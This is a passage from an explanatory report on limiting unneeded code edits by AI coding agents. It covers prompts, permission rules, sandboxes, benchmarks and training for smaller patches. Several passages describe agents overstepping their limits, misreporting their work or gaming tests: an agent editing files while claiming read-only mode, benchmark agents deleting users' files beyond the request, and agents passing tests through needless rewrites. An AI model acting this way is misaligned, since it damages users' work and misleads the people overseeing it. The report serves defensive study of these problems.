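Asking for a smaller change can prevent necessary edits as well as unnecessary ones. Suppose the shop's user writes "Change only `invoice_date` and touch nothing else." An agent that follows this instruction leaves `invoice_month` broken, and the shop's one test still passes.

The single-function experiments can't detect this, because their functions have no callers in the test. Luo and colleagues provide the closest evidence from repositories. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished patches from four systems, along with the issue and the relevant code but no test results, and asked it for more concise versions.

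| System that wrote the patches | Lines changed compared with developers, before | After | Tasks solved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | +691% | +42% | 333 | 303 |
| OpenHands | +127% | +8% | 359 | 330 |
| Moatless | +133% | +22% | 354 | 310 |
| Agentless | +18% | +1% | 254 | 215 |

The patches became much smaller, so a prompt can shrink repository patches when shortening them is the whole task. But each system lost between 29 and 44 solved tasks. Agentless lost 39 even though its patches were originally only slightly larger than the developers', perhaps because the model had little surplus to remove and cut something useful. Some losses may also have come from ordinary rewriting mistakes.

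Under a strict instruction, a model can still fail by changing too much as well as too little. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* examines patches that contained some correct edits but failed the tests. In 31.4% of them, the model had made no unneeded edits but had missed at least one bug. In 39.2%, it had fixed every planted bug but broken something else. Over-editing did at least as much damage as omission in that sample, but the bugs were independent of each other, so the benchmark probably understates the risk of overlooking a caller.

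A better instruction limits the agent to the purpose of the change instead of a place in the code. Anthropic's sample wording does this by allowing changes that are clearly necessary. For the shop, a user might write:

```text
Make invoice_date put the year first. Find the code that uses its output
and update anything the new format would break. Leave everything else
alone, and list other problems instead of fixing them.
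```

This tells the agent to look for `invoice_month` and gives it a place for its remarks about orders without a date. The agent may still miss a caller or decide that consistent receipts are part of the job. The user can ask it to list every caller it checked. The list takes a minute to read and is especially useful when no test runs those functions, as in the shop.

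## Restricting which files and paths an agent may edit

An instruction such as "change only the login code" influences which edits the model attempts. Every edit goes through the harness, which can use a permission rule to block it whatever the instruction was. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", and text in a prompt or CLAUDE.md doesn't change what Claude Code allows.

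An Antigravity agent edited files while claiming to be in read-only mode. It was restricted only by written rules. An enforced read-only mode would have blocked the edits regardless of what the model wrote. But a harness can only enforce what a program can check, such as a file's path, and a path doesn't show whether an edit is necessary.

### Path rules in Claude Code

In Claude Code's permission settings, an allow rule lets an action proceed without a prompt, an ask rule requires the user's confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the action. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. A team that denies edits to all of `src` therefore can't use an allow rule to permit edits to `src/auth`.

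To limit the agent to two folders, the team can list the folders it may edit:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Edit(/src/auth/**)",
      "Edit(/tests/auth/**)"
    ]
  }
}
```

For edits elsewhere, Claude Code asks the user in Manual mode and refuses in dontAsk mode. In acceptEdits mode, it approves edits throughout the project, so these two rules would not limit its edits.

In Claude Code, a deny rule for `Edit` makes a file read-only. This suits files that an agent should never change, such as the generated files that one Cursor user's agent edited despite written rules. The rule has to use `Edit`, even for new files. Claude Code accepts a rule such as `Write(src/**)` but never applies it, so a team could wrongly believe it had protected a folder.

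The rules cover Claude Code's own editing tools and the shell commands it recognises as changing files, but not scripts that open and write files themselves. If the agent runs a formatter on the whole project, the formatter can change files that the agent couldn't have edited directly. On some individual setups, an extension the user has installed can also approve an edit that a deny rule would otherwise block. Companies can prevent this with centrally managed settings.

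### Hooks that check an edit first

A hook is a command that the harness runs at a set point in its work. Claude Code runs a PreToolUse hook before it carries out an action, and the hook can block the action, force a permission prompt or skip it. A hook that blocks an edit overrides an allow rule, but one that approves an edit can't override a deny rule.

The team writes the hook, so it can make the hook check more than the path. A hook could refuse any edit that changes more than 50 lines, or require the user's approval for any edit that adds `except Exception`. These checks are closer to reviewers' complaints than path checks are, but they are crude. A 50-line limit would block a necessary 60-line edit, but it would let an agent add 80 unneeded lines in two edits of 40, because the hook runs once for each action.

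### Sandboxes in Codex

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a program and any others it starts. A formatter running in a sandbox can't write outside the permitted folders. Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, and Codex relies on one by default.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which sets what Codex can do, from the approval policy, which sets when it must ask. For version-controlled folders, OpenAI recommends a preset that lets Codex edit files and run commands in the workspace without asking. It must still ask before editing files outside the workspace or using the network. Inside the workspace, only a few folders are read-only, such as `.git`, which holds the project's history.

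These defaults protect the rest of the computer but let Codex edit almost anything in the project. In the shop's date fix, Codex could reformat the billing file and change `receipt_date` without asking. It would probably have to ask before downloading the date library, because network access is off.

The `writable_roots` setting lets Codex write to additional folders. OpenAI's own configuration, described in *Running Codex safely*, adds `~/development`, which could hold all of a programmer's projects. OpenAI seems to use the setting to avoid needless interruptions, not to keep patches small.

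Codex also has a newer feature, still in beta, that can set narrower limits. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a permission profile gives each path read access, write access or none, and the more specific path wins. A team can therefore make the project read-only and open two folders inside it:

```toml
default_permissions = "login-fix"

[permissions.login-fix.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
":tmpdir" = "write"

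[permissions.login-fix.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"
"src/auth" = "write"
"tests/auth" = "write"
```

The `:minimal` line lets commands read the system files they need, and `:tmpdir` gives them somewhere to put temporary files. If the older `sandbox_mode` setting appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex normally follows that setting and ignores the profile. A team can check for this by asking the agent to edit a forbidden file.

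### Aider, Cursor and rules in the repository

In Aider, the user chooses which files the agent may edit by adding them to the chat, and can add others as read-only. Cursor's Ask mode answers questions without editing anything, so it doesn't help someone who wants a small change.

A repository can have its own limits, which apply regardless of the harness contributors use. On GitHub, a project can list the owners of particular paths in a CODEOWNERS file and require an owner's approval before anyone merges a change to those paths. The agent can still edit the files, so its user still has to deal with unrequested edits, but a change to billing code, for example, can't be merged until the code's owner approves it.

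### A login fix limited to two folders

In this invented example, a shop's website locks customers out after five wrong passwords and never lets them back in. The user tells the agent, "Locked-out customers should be able to log in again after 15 minutes. Please fix this." The agent may read the whole project but edit only files in `src/auth` and `tests/auth`.

The website records that a customer is locked out, but not since when. The fields of a customer record are in a shared type, `Customer`, which the billing code also uses. It is in `src/types`, outside the two folders, and the fix needs one more field:

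```diff
 @dataclass
 class Customer:
     email: str
     locked: bool = False
+    locked_at: datetime | None = None
```

| Edit the agent tries to make | Where | Result under the rule | Was that right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the customer after 15 minutes | `src/auth` | Allowed | Yes |
| Test the new time limit | `tests/auth` | Allowed | Yes |
| Restyle the login page | `src/web` | Stopped | Yes |
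| Tidy the billing code that reads `Customer` | `src/billing` | Stopped | Yes |
| Rewrite the password check and rename its variables | `src/auth` | Allowed | No, nobody needed it |
| Add a class for future lockout rules | `src/auth` | Allowed | No, nobody needed it |
| Add `locked_at` to `Customer` | `src/types` | Stopped | No, the fix needs it |

A path rule works well against collateral changes in distant files, but it doesn't prevent unneeded edits next to the fix. Only 43% of the blocks that Goel and colleagues flagged as unneeded were outside the functions that the developers had edited. A path rule has to allow edits to those functions, or it would block the developers' fix. It could therefore have stopped at most that 43%, and probably less, because some of those blocks were presumably in the same files or folders as the fix.

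Blocking the edit to `Customer` could do more harm than the edits the rule misses. A careful agent would stop and report that it needs the field. Another might write a worse fix than it could have without the rule, such as keeping the lockout times in a dictionary in `src/auth`, where edits are allowed. The tests would pass, but the dictionary would be empty after the website restarts, and anyone locked out at that moment would stay locked out permanently.

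It is therefore better for the harness to ask for the user's approval than to block an edit when the limit might be wrong. In Manual mode, Claude Code would show the user the edit to `Customer`, and the user could approve one new field in a few seconds. Blocking edits outright is more suitable for paths that no task should touch. Limiting a task to a list of folders also makes the user guess where the fix belongs before the agent has looked for the fault, and the next task needs a new list.

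Edits within the permitted folders can also have effects outside them. OpenAI warns that other tools or people may later run an agent's files outside the sandbox. For example, a setup file in `tests/auth` would run on a colleague's computer whenever they ran the login tests.

### What two benchmarks show about harnesses

Two benchmarks from the same research group suggest that the harness strongly affects how often agents exceed their authority. Both cover many kinds of action, such as deleting files, reading passwords and changing settings, so their figures don't measure how often agents make unrequested code edits.

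Qu and colleagues built the first, OverEager-Gen. It has 500 scenarios, each with a harmless request and a list of actions the request doesn't cover. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and the only copy of some passwords. Deleting the passwords exceeds the request. Across about 7,500 runs, agents took a listed action 5.4% to 27.7% of the time in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, depending on the model, and 0.2% to 4.5% of the time in OpenHands.

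The paper attributes the gap to permission gating, and describes OpenHands as a harness that requires confirmation before continuing. But according to its appendix, the researchers had switched off confirmation requests in OpenHands, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Something else about OpenHands, perhaps its prompt or its tools, must have caused the gap. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks than the other three, so it didn't score well merely by doing less. The experiment can't show what effect approval requests or path rules have, because the agents ran without them.

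The researchers also tested the effect of stating the limits in the prompt. They ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a passage that set out what the user had consented to:

| Model in Claude Code | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |

Telling an agent its limits therefore helped a lot in these scenarios, even without enforcement. The effect was much smaller in the main benchmark, which varied the wording, files and distractions at the same time. GLM-4.6 exceeded the request there in 14.4% of runs with no stated limit and 11.8% of runs with an explicit one, a difference that could be due to chance.

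Scope creep is the benchmark category closest to this report's subject. In a repeat of the benchmark, Claude Code, OpenHands and Gemini CLI had no violations in this category, and Codex CLI had a rate of 9.3%. The category has only 25 scenarios, which is too few to rank the harnesses on over-editing.

For the second benchmark, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, ran four harnesses with five models each, 500 times per combination. Agents exceeded the request in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. The harness accounted for 56.1% of the variation between the 20 combinations, the model for 20.8%, and the particular pairing of harness and model for the rest. That agrees with the first benchmark about the importance of the harness, but the order of the harnesses is quite different. These are the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

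| Harness | OverEager-Gen | *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands went from the lowest rate to the highest. A likely reason is that *SNARE* also counts a run as overeager if the agent adds or deletes any file that the scenario didn't provide for, even one the user would have accepted. A harness whose agents often leave scratch files behind would therefore do badly. This measure would not count a needless rewrite of 80 lines in an existing file, unless the scenario had a specific rule against that edit.

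Qu and colleagues describe the 19.51% as a rate of elicited behaviour, so it also doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary work. They steered the runs towards scenarios that had already caused trouble and added pressure to the requests. One of the added phrases is "Feel free to clean up anything else", which many users would regard as permission.

The two benchmarks show that the same model may behave very differently in another harness, but not which harness a developer should choose. Goel and colleagues' comparison of harnesses suggested that the choice may matter less for unneeded code.

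### The cost of approving every edit

A person who reviews each edit before it is applied can reject an unrequested change inside a permitted file, which a path rule can't do. Claude Code also lets the user attach a comment to a refusal, such as "leave the password check alone". The agent receives the comment as the reason and continues working, whereas a refusal without a comment usually stops it.

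Approving edits one at a time takes up the user's attention. If the agent makes 30 edits and each takes 20 seconds to judge, the user spends ten minutes on approvals and can't do much else meanwhile. The user also has to judge each edit before the patch is complete, so a new helper function may look reasonable until later edits show that only one line calls it. Someone who has approved 25 sensible edits may well stop reading before the 26th, though neither benchmark tested this.

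Both companies offer ways to reduce approval requests. In Claude Code, the user can approve file changes for the rest of the session, or use auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. In Codex, a second agent can review the requests, checking for data theft, attempts to find passwords, weakened security and destructive actions. It reviews only actions that already need approval, so an edit inside the sandbox, such as adding an unneeded class to `src/auth`, goes ahead without this review.

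A team can make approvals more useful by requiring them only for edits outside set paths. In the login example, Claude Code could edit the two folders freely and ask before editing anything else. The user would get a request for the new field in `Customer`, which they should approve, and requests for the login page and the billing code, which they should refuse. They would still have to look for the rewritten password check in the finished diff.

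## Training models to edit less, and cleaning up afterwards

Instructions and file restrictions don't change the model. A model maker could instead train the model to make smaller edits, or a harness could shorten the patch after the agent finishes. Researchers have tested the training approach mostly on small models, and the clean-up approach on patches written by large models.

### What a reward for passing tests teaches

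In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored best. If the score depends only on the tests, a short patch and a bulky one that both pass get the same score, as in the delivery charge example.

Such a score may even encourage large patches, because a model that can't find a bug can sometimes pass the tests, and earn full marks, by rewriting the whole function.

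In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and rewarded only correctness. The models fixed more bugs as training went on, but their edits also grew, eventually to more than 0.6 changed lines for every line of the original program.

### A reward that counts extra edits

Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for extra edits. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 4,141 programs that they had broken themselves, so they knew the smallest fix for each. The penalty is the excess edit distance, the amount a repair changes beyond that fix as a share of the function's length:

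```text
repair passes the tests:  reward = 0.1 - excess edit distance
repair fails:             reward = -0.2
```

A passing repair with an excess of 0.05 earns 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. One with an excess of 0.35 earns 0.1 − 0.35 = −0.25, which is worse than failing. At an excess of 0.3, a passing repair earns the same as a failing one.

The model makes 16 attempts at each program, and training favours those with above-average rewards. Training therefore favours small correct repairs over large ones, but if every correct attempt is very large, it favours the failed attempts.

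With a reward for correctness alone, the trained model passed 73.5% of the tasks with an average excess of 0.189. With the penalty added, it passed 78.2% with an average excess of 0.050. The penalty therefore didn't make the model fix fewer bugs, at least on these programs.

The measure ignores formatting, so the reward wouldn't train a model to leave the shop's quotation marks unchanged. The reward also penalises a sensible repair that differs from the known fix.

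### Four ways to train the same model

Reinforcement learning is slow because the model must keep generating and testing new attempts. Zhu and colleagues compared it with three methods that learn from a fixed set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the known smallest repairs. In a filtered version, the model makes eight attempts at each program before training, then trains on the three passing attempts closest to the known fix. Preference training uses the same eight attempts, but teaches the model to favour the closest passing repair over the most distant one.

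The researchers tested each trained model on the kinds of fault it had seen in training and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping `break` with `continue` or `min` with `max`. They also gave it LiveCodeBench, a general test of programming, on which the untrained model scored 32.6%:

| Training | Passed, familiar faults | Passed, new faults | Excess, new faults | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
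| The same, on filtered attempts | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning gave excellent results on the kinds of faults used in training, but on new kinds only a minority of the model's repairs passed. The model had apparently learned to reverse particular kinds of damage. It also lost nearly half of its score on general programming. It did very little excess editing on the new faults, but that measurement covers only the repairs that passed.

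Preference training and reinforcement learning fixed almost the same share of new faults, but reinforcement learning left about half as much excess and didn't reduce general programming ability. When the researchers repeated the experiment with exactly one fault per program, preference training left less excess than reinforcement learning (0.013 against 0.024) but passed fewer of the tasks (64.0% against 75.3%).

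The untrained model, which the main comparison leaves out, passed 74.5% in the repeat, with an excess of 0.089. Reinforcement learning therefore removed almost three quarters of the excess and left the pass rate about the same.

The model may not need to learn much to edit less. Reinforcement learning worked nearly as well when the researchers froze the model and trained only a small set of added parameters. They conclude that minimal editing is closer to a preference than to a new skill.

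The trained models also made smaller repairs to real Java bugs, although they had trained only on artificial Python bugs. The test used bugs from Defects4J, a collection from real projects, and included only those that people had fixed within one method. The average number of token edits fell from 51.9 to 35.3 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 40.3 to 34.5 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Pass rates hardly changed, but they started low, at 7.4% and 14.9%, so these averages cover only the few bugs that such small models can fix.

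### Rewards without a known smallest fix

For most real bugs, nobody knows the smallest fix, so we can't calculate how far a repair exceeds it. Ke and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a model's repairs with each other. In their method, PRepair, the model first breaks correct programs itself, and the researchers keep a varied selection of the results. The model then learns to repair these broken programs.

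During the repair stage, an incorrect attempt earns 0 and a correct one earns 1 minus a penalty. The penalty applies only when a large enough share of the attempts at that program succeed, so the model learns to fix bugs before it learns to keep the fixes small. The penalty increases with the size of the repair relative to the other correct ones. If the maximum penalty is 0.5, for example, a correct repair of average size earns 0.75, one a standard deviation larger earns about 0.63, and one a standard deviation smaller earns about 0.87. In this example, even the largest correct repair earns more than a failed one, whereas the reward used by Zhu and colleagues can rank it lower.

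The researchers counted how often a repair passed the tests, and how often it passed while changing no more lines than the reference fix. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Model | Python, passed | Python, passed and no larger than the reference | Verilog, passed | Verilog, passed and no larger than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Untrained, with a request for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
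| Trained for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Trained with PRepair | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Training for correctness made the model better at fixing bugs, but it also made the model change much more code than necessary. PRepair kept the gain in correctness and reversed the increase in unnecessary changes, limiting them far more than asking the model for minimal changes did. In Verilog, nearly every passing repair was as small as the reference. That result may look better than it should because the test and training programs came from the same collection and models had planted the bugs in both. The Python result is more convincing because the training and test programs came from different collections.

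Small edits can also make a model faster. Some systems guess the next stretch of output by copying it from the original code, then have the model check the guess. The less the model changes, the more guesses it accepts. By the paper's formula, a system that guesses ten tokens at a time would run about four times as fast at an edit cost of 0.1 as at 0.6. Model makers therefore have a commercial reason to train for small edits, even if customers don't complain about large ones.

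### Teaching a model to copy

*PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changes how supervised fine-tuning weights tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token of the corrected program equally. PAFT lines up the broken and corrected programs and gives extra weight to the tokens they share, which penalises the model more for altering code it should have copied. It trains on both the broken and the corrected code, starting with the smallest repairs.

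One bug in Defects4J shows the intended effect of PAFT. A loop stopped at the first option that didn't apply instead of skipping to the next one, and the fix is to replace `break` with `continue`. The untrained model rewrote the surrounding logic and failed the tests. After ordinary fine-tuning, it fixed the bug but also added a check for empty values, like the input check in the shop's patch. After PAFT, it only replaced `break` with `continue`.

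Across two Java benchmarks and three models, PAFT raised the share of bugs fixed on the first attempt by up to 65.6% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and cut the average edit distance by up to 32.6%. Patches didn't become smaller in every setting, and the absolute fix rates were modest. On Defects4J, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fixed 10.1% of bugs with PAFT, compared with 5.9% for AdaPatcher, an earlier method based on preference training.

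PAFT's gains seem to conflict with the poor result for supervised fine-tuning in the Qwen3 experiment, but the training data may explain the difference. PAFT used 1,535 attempts at many kinds of programming problems, while the Qwen3 model trained on a short list of mechanical faults that it could memorise. No study has compared the methods on the same data.

### Whether this would work on a frontier model

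The models in these three training studies have 3 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have. Excess editing fell during training at every size Zhu and colleagues tried, which is mildly encouraging. But some large models already edit short functions sparingly. Claude Opus 4.7 had an excess of only 0.07 without any training by the researchers, so it has less to gain than GPT-5.5.

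A larger doubt is that a reward based on one function can't teach an agent to leave `receipt_date` alone or to do without a date library. When Luo and colleagues tried PRepair on SWE-bench Verified, it solved 49 to 102 fewer tasks than the four agent systems they compared it with. Its patches weren't reliably small either. When it worked from the code that SWE-agent had located, it changed 462% more lines than the developers had. A similar reward applied to whole repositories might do better, but it would need a way to distinguish necessary changes to a second file from unnecessary ones.

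### A second model that shortens the patch

Luo and colleagues trained a separate model to shorten patches written by agents. Their tool, RECAP, gives this refiner the issue, the relevant code and the patch, and asks for a more concise version. Improving an existing patch is easier than fixing the bug from scratch, so the refiner can be much smaller than the model that wrote the patch. The main version of the refiner has 27 billion parameters.

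The refiner needs examples of long patches paired with short ones. The researchers assembled 5,540:

| Source | Cases | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single functions | 1,227 | A correct solution that rewrites more | A correct solution that keeps more of the original |
| Tangled commits | 533 | A fix mixed with other work | The fix alone |
| SWE-bench training tasks | 3,780 | A model's bulky patch | The developers' patch |

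A language model made the bulky patches by padding the developers' fixes with needless helpers, extra checks, comments and renamed variables, or by writing long patches from scratch. In 328 of the cases, the input was already concise and the right answer was to leave it unchanged. Without such cases, a refiner might learn to cut something from every patch.

The results are much better than those from asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the same patches, which lost between 29 and 44 solved tasks per system:

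| System that wrote the patches | Lines changed compared with developers, before | After | Tasks solved, before | After | Fixes broken | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | +691% | +25% | 333 | 357 | 19 | 43 |
| OpenHands | +127% | −3% | 359 | 363 | 19 | 23 |
| Moatless | +133% | +5% | 354 | 350 | 28 | 24 |
| Agentless | +18% | −10% | 254 | 258 | 27 | 31 |

RECAP repaired 121 patches that had failed, but it broke 93 of the 1,300 that had solved their tasks, or about 7%. The totals show only the net gain of 28, which doesn't help users whose working patches it broke.

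RECAP can also run tests and keep the shorter patch only if it passes. In that mode it broke nothing and raised the number of solved tasks by 23 to 42 per system. But it used the benchmark's own tests, which a real user wouldn't have. With weaker tests, some shorter patches would pass despite having lost part of the fix.

The refiner may have removed some lines worth keeping. SWE-bench stores the developers' tests separately from their fixes, so the short versions the refiner learned from contain no tests. It may have learned to delete an agent's tests along with the unneeded code, which would look like an improvement in the line counts.

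After supervised fine-tuning alone, the refiner cut so aggressively that an average of 276 tasks per system remained solved, fewer than the 293 for the untrained model. Preference training then raised the average to 332. The researchers say it taught restraint by contrasting good patches with overly aggressive ones. But they also describe the rejected patches as longer than the developers', which should have encouraged even more cutting, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

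### Stopping early, justifying each block, and reverting

A harness could also clean up a patch without a specially trained model. Goel and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on patches from current models, using only information an agent would have at the time.

The simplest fix is to stop the agent when its own tests first pass, on the theory that it then starts polishing. In 3,031 patches that agents had kept editing after that point, stopping there raised the necessity precision of the code (the share of blocks the patch needs) only from 0.700 to 0.710. Most of the unneeded code was already there by then, and most of the later edits touched tests and documentation or cancelled each other out.

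The second method shows the model its finished patch, asks it to justify each block, and drops the blocks it can't justify. The third reverts one block at a time and leaves that block out if the visible tests still pass. The visible tests are the ones the agent ran itself and, in the stricter version, the project's existing tests too.

| Method | Patches it covered | Share of removed blocks that were unneeded | Share of unneeded blocks it removed | Patches that still solved the task |
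|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to justify each block | 6,345 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Revert while the agent's tests pass | 2,495 | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Revert while the agent's and the project's tests pass | 2,495 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

The third and fourth columns are precision and recall. For both, a block counts as needed if the task's tests fail without it or if the developers' patch behaves the same way. If only the tests are used, the precision of the model's own review rises to 78.5% and its recall falls to 28.8%.

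Reverting finds nearly twice as much unneeded code as asking the model does, but more than half of what it removes was needed. The stricter version removed 863 blocks, of which about 400 were unneeded, and broke around 270 patches. That is roughly two broken patches for every three unneeded blocks removed, a poor trade-off for a tool that runs unattended. Reverting also works only when the agent has run tests that the harness can repeat reliably, which ruled out almost two thirds of the patches.

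### What tests can't decide

The wrongly removed blocks were mostly code for behaviour that no visible test exercised. The shop's patch would suffer in the same way. Suppose the agent has updated the old date test and written a new one for the customer option:

| Part of the patch | Does a visible test fail without it? | What reverting does | Was that right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New date pattern | Yes | Keeps it | Yes |
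| Repair of `invoice_month` | No | Removes it | No, the shop needs it |
| Input check | No | Removes it | Yes |
| Changed `receipt_date` | No | Removes it | Yes |
| Option for each customer | Yes, the agent's own | Keeps it | No, nobody asked for it |

The clean-up keeps the customer option only because the agent wrote a test for it. It would also keep most of an agent's extra code if the agent tested that code thoroughly.

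When a model reviews its own edits, it uses the request as well as the code, and this seems to help. Among blocks that weren't needed to pass the task's tests, models dropped 40.5% of those that changed behaviour the developers had left alone, but only 14.7% of those that matched the developers' changes. Their reviews therefore separated the two kinds to some extent without access to the developers' patch. Models still kept most blocks of both kinds, perhaps because whatever leads a model to add an input check often leads it to keep the check on review.

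A harness could combine the methods by testing which blocks it can revert without making a test fail, and then showing those blocks to the user. In the shop example, the user would see three such blocks and could choose to keep the repair of `invoice_month` in a few seconds. Nobody has tested whether users would choose well, and each block requires another run of the tests.

Most unneeded code enters the patch while the agent is writing the fix, so Goel and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning models on successful runs, after removing the blocks that the tests don't need. The same gap in the tests would matter more in training, because if the cleaned examples often lacked repairs to untested callers, the model could learn to leave functions like `invoice_month` broken.
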